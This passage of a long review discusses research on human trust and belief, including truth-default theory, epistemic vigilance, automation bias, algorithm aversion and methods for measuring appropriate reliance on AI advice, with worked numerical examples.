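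Richter and colleagues also describe research by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which expecting deception did make a difference, unlike in the experiment with the smiling men. Participants first learned to associate some faces with true messages and others with false ones. When they then saw a face they distrusted, a word such as "hollow" helped them respond to its opposite, "full", more than to a synonym. Distrust seems to have brought the opposite idea to mind within a fraction of a second.

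In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, and Vorms and colleagues suggest that people initially take these to be false. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) describe this result more cautiously. People identified plausible statements correctly significantly more often when they were true than when they were false, but the opposite pattern for implausible statements was only a trend. The data are therefore better evidence that the bias disappears for implausible statements than that it reverses.

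In *Belief*, the philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum still defend Spinoza's view. They accept that people can check a claim's plausibility, source and fit with their existing beliefs, but think this takes attention and happens only sometimes, chiefly when people expect an attack on their beliefs. They also argue that the crime reports show more than a failure of memory, because readers used the false details as premises when deciding on a criminal's sentence. Porot and Mandelbaum claim that people can't reject information while they are busy with something else, but Richter and colleagues' participants did. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than Gilbert's, that people tend to accept a statement when it is plausible, when they know nothing that bears on it, and when they have no attention to spare.

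### Levine's truth default

Levine set out truth-default theory in a 2014 article and later in a book, *Duped*. The theory concerns whether people think a speaker is honest, rather than how they process a sentence. According to the theory, the possibility of deception usually doesn't come to mind. If a colleague says he was late because of the trains, the listener usually believes him without considering whether he is lying. Clare and Levine reported evidence of this in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019). Participants saw truthful and deceptive messages and listed their thoughts about them. They seldom mentioned honesty unless the researchers brought it up.

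The theory rests on the claim that most people rarely lie. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the previous 24 hours. About 60 per cent reported none, and about 5 per cent told nearly half of the lies reported. Respondents may not have answered honestly, but if the pattern is roughly right, most messages are honest and a few people tell a large share of the lies. Levine also argues that people usually lie only when the truth would stop them from getting what they want. A listener who doubted everyone would catch a few liars but offend many honest people.

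Listeners do not catch many lies as they hear them. Sperber and colleagues, who disagree with Levine on much else, summarise research showing that lies are hard to detect from a speaker's manner, even for trained observers and even when the liars are three years old. Levine's research suggests that people mostly discover lies later, from physical evidence, a third party or a confession.

Several things can make a listener stop presuming that a speaker is honest. She may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie or seems shifty, or that the story contradicts itself or known facts, or someone else may warn her. If her suspicion is strong enough, she starts to weigh the evidence. Otherwise she goes back to presuming honesty.

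### The Park–Levine formula

Park and Levine published a simple formula in 2001 for how often a person judges honesty correctly:

accuracy = (hit rate on truths × share of truths) + (hit rate on lies × share of lies)

The hit rate on truths is the proportion of honest messages that she judges to be honest, and the hit rate on lies is the proportion of lies that she judges to be lies. Suppose a judge is right about 70 per cent of truths and 40 per cent of lies. Her accuracy then depends on how many of the messages are honest:

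- If 90 per cent are honest: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.67
- If 50 per cent are honest: 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.55

When lies become more common, the accuracy of someone who leans towards belief can fall from 67 to 55 per cent, even though she is just as good at spotting them. Many laboratory experiments on lie detection use equal numbers of truths and lies, so they make people who lean towards belief look less accurate than they would in ordinary life.

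Someone who believed every message would be right 90 per cent of the time if 90 per cent of messages were honest, and 50 per cent of the time if half were. In the first case, she would do much better than the judge who tries to tell truths from lies. With that judge's hit rates, believing everything gives more correct judgements whenever more than about 57 per cent of messages are honest.

But accuracy counts every mistake equally. Among 100 messages of which 90 are honest, the judge catches four of the ten lies and wrongly doubts 27 honest messages. Catching those four lies is worth the 27 false doubts only if believing a lie does more than about seven times as much harm as doubting an honest message (27 ÷ 4 = 6.75), which may well be true for a bank employee approving large transfers.

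The formula assumes that a judge's two hit rates stay the same when the share of honest messages changes. Levine, Kim and colleagues tested this in 2006 by varying that share. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the share increased, as the formula predicts. The assumption is reasonable when people don't know the share. Someone who learns that half the messages she is judging are lies will probably believe fewer of them, which would change her hit rates.

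Sperber and colleagues object to the idea that people trust by default. If people examine messages only when circumstances call for it, they have to recognise those circumstances, and it is hard to see how they could do so without already being vigilant. A listener can't notice that a story contradicts known facts unless she is in some way comparing the two. Levine can reply that noticing a contradiction is passive, like noticing a smell of gas, and doesn't require her to wonder whether anyone is lying. This reply answers the objection, but it also brings his theory close to theirs.

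### The argument for epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental checks that people apply to what others tell them. They use the example of a crowded street to explain how vigilance can coexist with trust. Walkers trust one another not to collide with them, but they also watch where others are going, usually without being aware of it, and pay closer attention to anyone who is staggering or looking at the sky. Sperber and colleagues think listeners monitor speakers in much the same way.

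Sperber and colleagues mainly argue that vigilance evolved together with communication. Listeners want true and useful information, while speakers want to affect their listeners, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. Their interests therefore often overlap but seldom coincide. If listeners lost more from lies than they gained from truths, they would do better to stop listening, and communication would die out. People communicate constantly, so they must be calibrating their trust well enough to benefit on average.

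Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, uses the same reasoning to argue against the old idea that people are strongly gullible, by which he means that they accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others. He reviews evidence that people check whether a message is plausible given what they already believe, whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and whether its arguments are good.

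The checks on a source can be specific. Sperber and colleagues give the example of trusting Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. But such judgements take effort, and people often fall back on a quickly formed general impression of the speaker. Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person was. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had no time limit, though this agreement doesn't mean either group was right.

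Much of the experimental evidence for vigilance comes from children, who should be the easiest people to fool. Sperber and colleagues report that children notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and that by the age of two they often try to correct statements they think are false. At three, they seem to prefer informants who have been accurate before and informants who are kind, and they take into account what others have told them about an informant's character. At four, they can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. The experiments make the relevant differences between informants easy to see, so they show that young children can use such information but not how often they would find it for themselves.

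Sperber and colleagues also offer an explanation for why people might seem to believe whatever they understand. In their example, Andy complains that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan, who is bringing it, has money. Andy had thought Joan was a badly paid academic, but he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He could have kept his earlier belief by taking her to mean that Joan has some money, as nearly everyone does, but that would not answer his complaint. To reach his interpretation, he has to consider what would follow if Barbara were right, though he may still decide that she is wrong. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust, and suggest that it may produce a mild bias towards acceptance without amounting to belief.

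Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not strongly gullible, because attempts to influence them in large numbers usually fail. Flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on presidential elections, medieval priests struggled to get peasants to follow Christian teaching, and Nazi propaganda did little to change most Germans' opinions. In his view, people are more likely to reject a valuable message, such as the case for vaccination, than to accept a false one. When false beliefs do spread, it is often because they are intuitive. For example, someone who knew no astronomy would readily believe that the earth is flat.

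### Objections to Mercier

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it may appear, because communication only has to benefit listeners on average. Suppose that 95 of every 100 messages each benefit a listener who believes them by one unit, and the other five are lies that each harm her by ten. She still gains 45 units overall by believing everything. Sperber and colleagues would answer that lies are rare partly because listeners are vigilant, and that liars would multiply if nobody checked. But if people mostly find out about lies afterwards, as Levine argues, the fear of later discovery could also deter liars. Listeners would then need to remember who had deceived them more than they would need to spot lies as they heard them.

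Successful fraud is a more direct problem. Mercier opens his book by describing how a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without a wallet talked him out of 20 euros. He compares the trick to that of Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson would greet strangers as old acquaintances, complain that people no longer trusted each other, and challenge them to lend him their watches. Mercier argues that the victims didn't wholly trust Thompson but found it too awkward to show distrust to someone who looked like a gentleman. Giving in to avoid awkwardness resembles persuadability, one of the two factors in the Gullibility Scale, and it means that a vigilant person can still be defrauded.

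The anthropology blog *Traditions of Conflict* draws the opposite conclusion from the same story. Its *Book Review* of Mercier accepts that people are not intrinsically gullible but disputes that deception is therefore rare. It argues that every society has conventions that make it embarrassing to challenge a doctor or a gentleman, and that someone will take advantage of them. It also cites sorcerers and secret societies, which have been common in human history and have profited from knowledge outsiders could not check. The review suggests that vigilance may even have made deception more elaborate, because shamans competing for a wary audience have to put on a better performance.

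The failures of mass persuasion are also weaker evidence against gullibility than they seem. An advertisement or a campaign leaflet reaches people who didn't ask for it and usually know the sender wants something. Someone who throws away every leaflet is hard to influence, but she may be no better than anyone else at telling true leaflets from false ones. Fraud can also succeed when almost everyone resists it. A fraudster who sends a million messages and fools one person in a thousand has a thousand victims, even though Mercier would be right that 99.9 per cent of people resisted.

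### The illusory truth effect

Repetition creates a different difficulty for Mercier. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer. Hasher and colleagues first reported this "illusory truth effect" in 1977. Porot and Mandelbaum list studies that have found it for fake news, conspiracy theories and even claims that participants knew to be false. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, found that repetition also makes highly implausible statements seem truer.

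Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation is Spinoza's, that mere exposure to a claim causes belief. Gilbert and colleagues' third experiment in 1990 supports this view. Students who speed-read false sentences about an imaginary animal, the glark, were more likely about ten seconds later to judge those sentences true. But the theory still has to explain why a second reading makes a claim seem truer if everyone already accepts it on the first.

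A common alternative explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process something. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If most of what people hear is true, and several people independently repeat the true parts, a familiar claim is more likely to be true. Someone who argues that people are vigilant about what they are told can therefore describe familiarity as another low-effort check on plausibility. The check fails when the repetition comes from a single source, or when an experimenter has chosen what to repeat.

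The effect can be too small to change whether a person believes a claim. Someone who goes from certain to nearly certain that the earth is not square has shown the effect, but she still doesn't believe that it is square. The effect is most worrying for plausible claims on subjects that a person knows little about, where a small push may be enough to change her mind.

### What the theories predict for a fluent source

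All three theories predict, for different reasons, that people will accept many errors from a source that is usually right, always fluent and hard to check. Such a source might be a confident specialist, a well-written encyclopedia or an AI assistant.

On Gilbert's theory, a reader accepts each answer as she reads it, and whether she later rejects a wrong one depends on how much attention she has left. She should therefore catch more errors when reading at a desk than when reading while she cooks. A general notice that the source can make mistakes should do little good if she is busy when she reads the answer. Even when she is concentrating, she will often have no reason to reject an error, because the source is hard to check. Richter and colleagues' results suggest, however, that she would reject errors that contradict something she already knows, even when she is busy.

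Levine's theory concerns dishonesty, so applying it to honest mistakes takes some extrapolation, but it fits them well because a sincere source that is wrong shows none of the signs that make people suspect a liar. It has no motive to deceive and doesn't hesitate, and if it is fluent enough, its errors may not contradict each other. Under the Park–Levine formula, a reader who accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones judges 86.5 per cent of answers correctly if the source is right nine times in ten. On a harder subject, where the source is right six times in ten, her accuracy falls to 61 per cent, and she sees nothing in the answers to alert her to the change. A warning from a third party should make her more suspicious, but unless it helps her tell which answers are wrong, she will also reject more of the right ones.

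On Sperber and Mercier's theory, the reader does check what she is told, but she has little evidence to check it against. She can't judge whether a claim is plausible if she doesn't know the subject. She can judge the source's competence only from its earlier answers, most of which she never verified, and from the quality of its prose. She may have no way to judge its goodwill. A clear explanation may persuade her even if one of its premises is false. She is also likely to save effort by forming one general impression of the source, so her trust has low specificity.

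The theories differ most clearly when the source is right and the reader is wrong. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure has taken a painkiller for years and is sure it is safe with her tablets, and the assistant correctly warns her that it isn't. If Mercier is right, she will probably dismiss the warning because it conflicts with what she believes, unless the assistant gives her a good argument or she has strong grounds for trusting the assistant. Under Levine's theory, the conflict could also make her suspicious. Oddly, Gilbert's original theory implies that she is more likely to believe the warning if something distracts her just after she reads it.

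## Automation bias, complacency and distrust of machines

Decades before AI assistants existed, psychologists studied how people rely on machines that are usually right and seldom checked. This work belongs to human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four ways people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator misses its failures or makes biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect people's performance, and leave the operator with whatever the machine can't do.

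Abuse is a useful category because it can explain the other failures. Suppose a factory automates its boiler and leaves one worker to watch the dials all night in case the controls fail. If his attention wanders and he misses a failure, an investigator could call this misuse, but his managers gave him a job that few people could do well.

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fire detector catches 99 per cent of fires and goes off in 1 per cent of checks when nothing is burning. If there is a fire in one check out of 10,000, the detector will give about 100 false alarms for every real one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms will almost always be right, but will also ignore the rare alarm for a real fire.

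### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is a failure to monitor automation closely enough, usually because the automation has worked well so far. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people performed two manual tasks while an automated system monitored a set of engine gauges. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

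A missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an ideal monitor, who looks at each gauge as often as its reliability warrants, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how often someone should look and evidence that they looked less often than that.

Automation bias is the use of an automated cue as a substitute for one's own search and checking. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. For example, a pilot might overlook falling oil pressure because no warning light came on. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

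Complacency concerns how people monitor automation, and automation bias concerns how they make decisions with it, but an omission error can involve both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether the two are separate phenomena, and uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity.

### The flight-simulator experiment

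Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* whether people with an automated aid miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

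The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's report to NASA on the research, *Automation*, gives the average number of correct responses. The figures for wrong instructions can be calculated from it by subtraction.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid correct (88 events)** | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| **Aid silent (6 events)** | 3.56 | 5.82 |
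| **Aid wrong (6 events)** | 2.08 | about 6 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In one study, students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about eleven correct responses when it was right and lost about six when it was silent or wrong. If students kept responding at the same rates, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. People may keep relying on it even then. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier research in which people continued to depend on automation that was right less than about 75 per cent of the time, even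 though they might have done better by ignoring it.

The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they guessed about 81 per cent, and they gave a similar guess for the accuracy of its instructions, which was also 94 per cent. People can therefore rely too much on a source without overestimating it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered these questions after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

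Students who made mistakes faced no consequences, and a gauge that nobody noticed returned to normal after ten seconds. Professional pilots also relied too much on automation in a test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). They flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire that they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

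Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In a study of 144 students who worked alone or in pairs, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Neither a partner, nor instructions to verify the aid's directives, nor the word "Verify" beside each directive measurably affected how many events they missed.

### The part played by attention

Skitka and her colleagues offered several explanations for these errors. People prefer to save mental effort, and they work less hard when they share a task, even with a machine. They may also treat a computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

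In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything, so he spends less time checking the equipment that has given him the least trouble, and each uneventful hour makes checking seem less necessary. If the equipment then fails silently, he misses the problem. If it gives a false warning, he may act without looking at the other instruments, or look at them without taking in what they show. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both beginners and experts were susceptible, and that practice alone did not solve the problem.

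This account explains why extra work makes complacency worse, as in the experiment with the engine gauges, but it fits Skitka's results less well. If the aid had let students shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target more accurately than students without it. They were not measurably more accurate, and the two groups reported equal effort. A modest improvement could have been too small to detect with only 80 students, but the students with the aid may also have just checked less, without using the spare attention for anything in particular.

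Attention also can't be the whole explanation if automation bias occurs when people have only one task. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found it did, and that linked the bias to how hard an automated answer is to verify. They also argue that some of the bias comes from how people decide. For example, someone who already suspects a diagnosis may too readily accept a computer's answer that confirms it.

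### Following a robot that had failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it fail. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of the 26 participants in the main experiment to a meeting room to fill in a survey. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen its earlier mistake.

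Only 13 of the first 26 participants had seen the robot perform badly. All 13 followed it, but that would not be very surprising even if as many as one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot. The researchers also tried other kinds of failure on 16 more people. Robinette told Research & Development World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

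A staged emergency may overstate trust. The participants knew they were in a university study and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them get hurt. They may have followed the robot because the study had asked them to follow it up to that point, in which case the result shows confidence in the researchers rather than in the machine. The robot's earlier failure was also fairly mild, since it eventually reached the right room, and a robot that navigates badly can still have accurate information about the exits.

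Some evidence counts against this objection. The Georgia Tech Research Institute says that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If participants followed the robot only to cooperate with the researchers, they should have followed it there too. The institute suggests instead that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But the simulations differed from the staged fire in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

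Holbrook, Holman and colleagues try to address the objection in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Participants in their virtual-reality experiment first explore a building by themselves, while a robot reminds them that they can go anywhere and leave by any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors before a gunman attacks, then gives bad advice and finally tries to lead them towards him. For comparison, some participants have a robot that switches off when the attack begins. The researchers report that people take the simulated attack seriously and behave much as participants did in the earlier staged emergencies. However, they give no figures for how many followed the robot, and people wearing a headset still know that the attack isn't real.

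### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments found that people gave up on a machine too quickly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked participants to make forecasts, such as using business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants saw the model's results before deciding whether to stake their earnings on its future forecasts or on a person's. They were less confident in the model and less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't seen its results, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

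No method can forecast a student's performance perfectly, so participants who watched the model saw it make mistakes. They were right to conclude that it was fallible, but they also needed to ask whether the person was more fallible.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then revised their estimates after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, the first group moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice and the second group moved 30 per cent. The researchers found the same preference when participants predicted how popular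 songs would be and how attractive one person would find another.

Differences in what the participants had seen explain much of the disagreement. Those in *Algorithm Appreciation* received advice without learning whether the algorithm had been wrong before, whereas many of those in *Algorithm Aversion* had seen the model make mistakes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* likewise cites findings that people's dependence on automation varies with how obvious its errors are. The students in the flight simulator had evidence of the aid's errors in front of them, but nobody pointed it out.

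People's willingness to rely on a machine also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate rather than someone else's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Ibrahim and colleagues list overestimating one's own ability among the causes of underreliance.

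The type of task seems to be a less reliable guide to whether people will trust an algorithm. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. But Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, which seems highly subjective.

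The robot experiment fits this pattern less easily, because people followed the robot after seeing it fail. But they had little time to think, and the failure they had seen was not in finding an exit. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* could choose calmly, and they had seen errors in the same task they were choosing a forecaster for. A visible error probably reduces reliance most when it is clearly relevant to the next decision and the person has an alternative ready.

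### Automation bias among professionals

Professional experience can make people rely on a machine less, as it did for Logg's forecasters, or leave them just as vulnerable, as it did with the pilots. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 total participants, and identified expertise and knowledge of AI as two of the factors that affect automation bias. Earlier reviews they summarise found that experience may reduce overreliance but does not eliminate it.

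In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. An error rate of 30 per cent is high for a system in clinical use, and radiologists who met so many errors at work might become warier of it.

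Language models raise the same problem in general medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT alongside ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

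Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. These averages cover all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases. The loss might be smaller in a clinic, where doctors can examine and question patients. But doctors in a busy clinic may have less time to check the advice than those in the trial, who were also free not to use it.

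## How appropriate reliance is measured

In the trial of doctors in Pakistan, those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored lower. Their scores don't show whether a doctor who made a wrong diagnosis had given up a right one because of the advice or would have been wrong anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out what people thought before they saw the advice and what they then did with it.

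### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

The easiest way to study reliance is to ask people how much they trust a system. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings of some kind, such as trust in the system or confidence in one's own decisions. But ratings only partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed an AI system's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

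A questionnaire produces one rating for the whole system, but people decide about each piece of advice separately and for reasons other than trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also give a high rating to a system that mostly agrees with them. A system's agreement with its users is weak evidence that it is accurate.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the advice people followed was right. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI system. Participants who reported more trust were slightly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. They were also more likely, by about the same amount, to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

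### From agreement to the judge-advisor design

The simplest behavioural measures count how often people go along with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right, so a high figure can be good or bad.

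Researchers can partly solve this by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, so the rise in overall appropriate reliance did not come from rejecting wrong advice more often. But someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have copied it or made the mistake independently.

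The judge-advisor design separates these possibilities. Psychologists developed it to study how people take advice from each other. The "judge" answers a question, receives an answer from the "advisor", and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

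Suppose a woman guesses that a man weighs 70 kg, an advisor says 80 kg, and she revises her guess to 74 kg. Her weight of advice is (74 − 70) ÷ (80 − 70) = 0.4. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* who moved an average of 45 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's estimate had an average weight of 0.45.

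The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice is the same as the initial answer, because the formula would divide by zero. Averages can also hide very different behaviour, since a group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and the other half ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether moving was a good idea. If the man weighs 72 kg, the woman's final guess is as far from the truth as her first.

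### Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios

For questions with a fixed set of answers, Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

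Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told right advice from wrong would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. They leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, because a person who then keeps her answer may be relying on the AI or on herself.

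The two ratios should be read together. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of about 72 per cent, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only about 30 per cent. They mostly kept their first answers, switching in about 30 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong.

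### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 100 questions, which have two possible answers. The AI is right on 80 and the person on 60, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong. The results are then:

- Both are right on 48 questions (0.80 × 0.60 × 100).
- Only the AI is right on 32.
- Only the person is right on 12.
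- Both are wrong on 8.

Each question has only two possible answers, so the person and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 44 questions. If the person reconsiders only when they disagree, her final score is the 48 questions both got right, plus the number of times she switches when only the AI is right, plus the number of times she keeps her answer when only she is right.

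| What the person does | Switches when only the AI is right (of 32) | Holds firm when only she is right (of 12) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Always switches | 32 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches at random in 73% of disagreements | 23.3 | 3.3 | 74.5 |
| Chooses when to switch | 30 | 6 | 84 |

The AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or about 73 per cent. The person who switches at random does so at the same rate, yet she scores about 75, less than the 80 she would get by always following the AI. If she can't tell good advice from bad, she should switch every time, because in each disagreement the AI has a 73 per cent chance of being right and she has only 27 per cent. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy can therefore raise her score to 80 but no higher.

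The person in the last row beats the AI because she can discriminate between right and wrong advice. If she had picked her 36 switches at random from the disagreements, she would have scored about 76. She switches in 30 of the 32 cases where the AI is right and she was wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 0.94. Her relative self-reliance is only 0.50, because she keeps her answer in 6 of the 12 cases where she was right and the AI is wrong.

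Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for when a person improves on the AI. The right answers she keeps by holding firm must outnumber the right answers she loses by refusing good advice:

relative self-reliance × 12 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 32

The person who chooses when to switch meets this condition because 6 > 2, and the difference of 4 is her advantage over the AI. The condition is hard to meet when the AI is much more accurate than the person. Even someone who never gave up a right answer but refused right advice 12 times would only equal the AI.

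The example also shows why the initial answer matters. The person who never switches might not look at the AI's answers, but her own will still match 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers by coincidence. A researcher who compared only her final answers with the advice would conclude that she overrelied on the AI in 40 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

### Relying at the wrong rate and on the wrong occasions

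Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual way of counting errors can lead to contradictions. The person in the example who switches at random scores lower than the AI alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. But nearly 17 of her roughly 25 errors come from accepting wrong advice and nearly 9 from rejecting correct advice, which suggests that she should follow it less.

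Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. They then compare her score with the best score an ideal decision-maker could get from the information in each question and the two answers. They also calculate the best score this ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

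The difference between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the restricted ideal score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, she would score 92 in the example, missing only the 8 questions that both get wrong. The losses, in number of questions, would be:

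| What the person does | Best score at that reliance level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 60 | 60 | 32 | 0 |
| Always switches | 80 | 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Switches at random in 73% of disagreements | 92 | 74.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Chooses when to switch | 88 | 84 | 4 | 4 |

The random switcher follows the AI at exactly the right rate, so all of her loss comes from poor discrimination. The person who chooses when to switch follows it 36 times, when 32 would have been ideal. She loses four questions because of the four extra switches. She loses another four because she refuses right advice twice and accepts wrong advice two more times than 36 switches required.

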